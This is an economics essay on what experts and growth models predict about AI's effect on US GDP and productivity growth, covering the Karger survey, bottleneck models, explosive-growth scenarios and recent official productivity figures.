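### What experts expect if AI becomes very capable

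Most of these estimates combine guesses about what AI will be able to do and how firms will use it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues separated the two in a survey of 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, and 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions.

The respondents forecast growth, then forecast it again assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, costs no more than a person, and is just as reliable. It can complete years of research in months or days. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. The table shows the median forecasts of annual US GDP growth.

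| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

In the rapid scenario, firms have something like Patel's thousand brilliant colleagues, yet the median economist still expects only one extra percentage point of growth by the late 2040s. Economists most often explained this by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing, and shortages of energy and chips. But the typical economist's range for those years ran from 1% to 7%, so few were confident.

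GDP growth somewhat understates the productivity gain the economists expected, because they also expected the share of adults in the workforce to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, and to 58.3% overall. With fewer workers producing the output, the rapid scenario adds about 1.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, compared with 1 point to GDP growth.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve. The finding is a reason to study firms closely, and it contradicts an argument Cunningham made in 2025. But the sample was small. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours.

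### Growth limited by what is essential and hard to improve

Growth models show what it would take for growth to rise much further. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts with Joseph Zeira's older model, in which people do every task until a machine can take it over. In the long run, output per worker then grows at g/(1−α), where g is TFP growth and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If g is 1%, output per worker grows at 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks and at 10% when they do nine-tenths.

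The model fits history badly. Machines have been taking over tasks since the industrial revolution, but American growth and the share of income going to the owners of capital were both fairly steady for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore assume that goods are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution below one. If machines make software cheap but not nursing, for example, people spend a smaller share of their income on software and a larger share on nursing. Growth then depends on the goods that are essential and whose production is hard to improve.

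In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. They end up doing almost every task, yet growth settles at about 2% a year and capital receives only about a third of income. This result requires that automation not be too fast relative to investment. Otherwise, capital's share of income can approach 100%, and growth depends only on how quickly the economy can build more machines.

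In the model, bottlenecks are also compatible with very large gains. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited machines, output can reach 1/(1−β)² times what people could produce alone, where β is the share of tasks that machines do. The limit is 4 times if machines do half of the tasks. It is 100 times if they do 90%, because the whole workforce can then work on the remaining tenth. The firm-level formula gave much lower ceilings because it held fixed the division of work between skilled staff and everything else. The gains therefore depend more on how fast AI takes over further tasks than on how well it does the tasks it already has.

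### More researchers without faster growth

Idea-based models give another reason to expect fast growth. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by their efficiency, so adding a million AI researchers should raise it greatly. But as EIG points out, the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak. For Romer's equation to hold, each researcher's efficiency must have fallen by more than three-quarters over that period.

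Nick Bloom and three other economists argue that ideas are getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. One possible reason is that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master a smaller share of it. Benjamin Jones suggests in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI could help by combining knowledge from many fields.

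Teresa Fort and her co-authors disagree. Using more than four decades of records on American firms, they find that firms get, if anything, more ideas per research dollar than before, and that ideas still help firms grow about as much as they used to. The change they find is a downward trend in growth common to all firms. The study does not identify the cause, but EIG suggests that firms are slower to copy the best ones, that fewer start-ups form as the workforce grows more slowly, and that large companies use political connections to hold back rivals.

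If ideas are getting harder to find, the economy needs a large supply of AI researchers, though that supply would have to keep growing to sustain faster growth. If Fort and her co-authors are right instead, AI researchers could produce many more ideas without changing the common trend.

Even within research, bottlenecks limit the gain from AI. Jones models a laboratory with a fixed budget and finds that the gain depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, his formula implies the following speed-ups over a laboratory that uses only people.

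| Share of tasks AI does | AI costs a hundredth as much as people | AI costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 28 times | 100 times |

In the top row, making AI free instead of merely very cheap adds little. Giving it more of the tasks adds far more.

### When growth becomes explosive

Forecasts of explosive growth come from models in which AI can do essentially all the work, including research. The economy can then use its output to build more AI workers, which produce more output and improve the technology, so a shortage of people doesn't slow growth. In a 2024 paper cited by Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives. A report from the funder Open Philanthropy, cited by Inference Magazine, gives a one-in-three chance of growth above 30% a year once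 AI can do every task. At that rate, the economy would double in less than three years.

These probabilities are conditional, so they are consistent with low forecasts for the next decade. If the number of human workers stayed constant, growth of 30% a year would raise output per worker by 69% every two years, far more than the 20% yardstick.

Inference Magazine doubts that AI research will speed up so easily, because computing power for experiments is scarcer than researchers. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times as much computing power would make work on the Gemini models about five times faster. AI systems that do research would use the same chips as the experiments, so a laboratory would use them only if they had better ideas than its human staff.

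### What the official figures show

American labour productivity has grown faster in recent years, but economists attribute little of the rise to AI. On 5 November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in businesses outside farming had risen at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Quarterly figures are unreliable. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4% in August, and the bureau raised this to 2.1% in November.

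Longer periods are more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. This 0.7-point increase matches the one in the top row of the conversion table. But growth has slowed while firms have been using more AI. It fell from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), and was 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

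Four economists at the Federal Reserve reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which was published in November 2026 but mostly completed in June. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

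Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in February 2026 that productivity gains from AI had begun to arrive. He believes measured productivity falls while firms reorganise around a new technology and rises later, which resembles what McElheran and colleagues found in factories. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, which is higher than the revised official figure. It adds that he co-founded a company that helps businesses introduce AI.

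Some evidence from individual industries supports him. In *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, Keynes describes research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that compared industries' recent productivity growth with their pre-pandemic trends. Growth had risen most in industries where workers reported saving the most time with AI. But the time savings are workers' own estimates, and productivity growth in these industries may have risen for other reasons.

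Spending on data centres can raise output before anyone uses AI productively. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) cites San Francisco Fed research that found underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of this investment. Estimates of how much AI investment adds to growth differ, and they do not measure what firms gain from using AI. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimates that it added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Economists at Goldman Sachs put its contribution in 2025 at "basically zero", as The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports. Much of the gap depends on how they treat imported chips, which do not count towards American GDP.

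### Which forecasts depend on how quickly firms absorb talent

Suppose new research showed that firms can put large numbers of skilled people to good use within a few months, and that the same is true of AI workers. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues would have the most reason to raise their forecasts for the rapid scenario, because slow diffusion was their most common reason for expecting modest growth. The IMF's estimate should also move towards the top of its range, since it depends explicitly on the speed of adoption. But both revisions would require firms to start using AI early as well as absorb it quickly.

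Cowen's forecast would change less. Suppose AI raises productivity by 10% within five years in the fast half of the economy, while the slow half takes thirty years to make the same gain. Annual growth would be more than a percentage point higher for the first five years, over twice his guess of half a point, but the increase would average only 0.3 points over the thirty years. Faster absorption would bring the gains forward without making them larger. To add half a point a year for thirty years, AI would have to keep improving or the slow half would have to gain much more.

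Faster absorption of AI by firms would barely change Acemoglu's estimate, which is low mainly because he thinks AI can profitably do few tasks. Even if firms achieved his ten-year gain in five years, it would add less than 0.15 percentage points a year to productivity growth. CBO might raise its allowance for AI, but its growth forecast also depends on workforce growth, which faster absorption would not increase.

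The forecasts of explosive growth would change least, since they already assume AI that can replace people throughout the economy. Evidence that firms absorb human recruits quickly does little to show whether such AI will exist. These forecasts depend much more on whether there are a few essential tasks that AI still can't do, because even a few can limit growth once machines do everything else.
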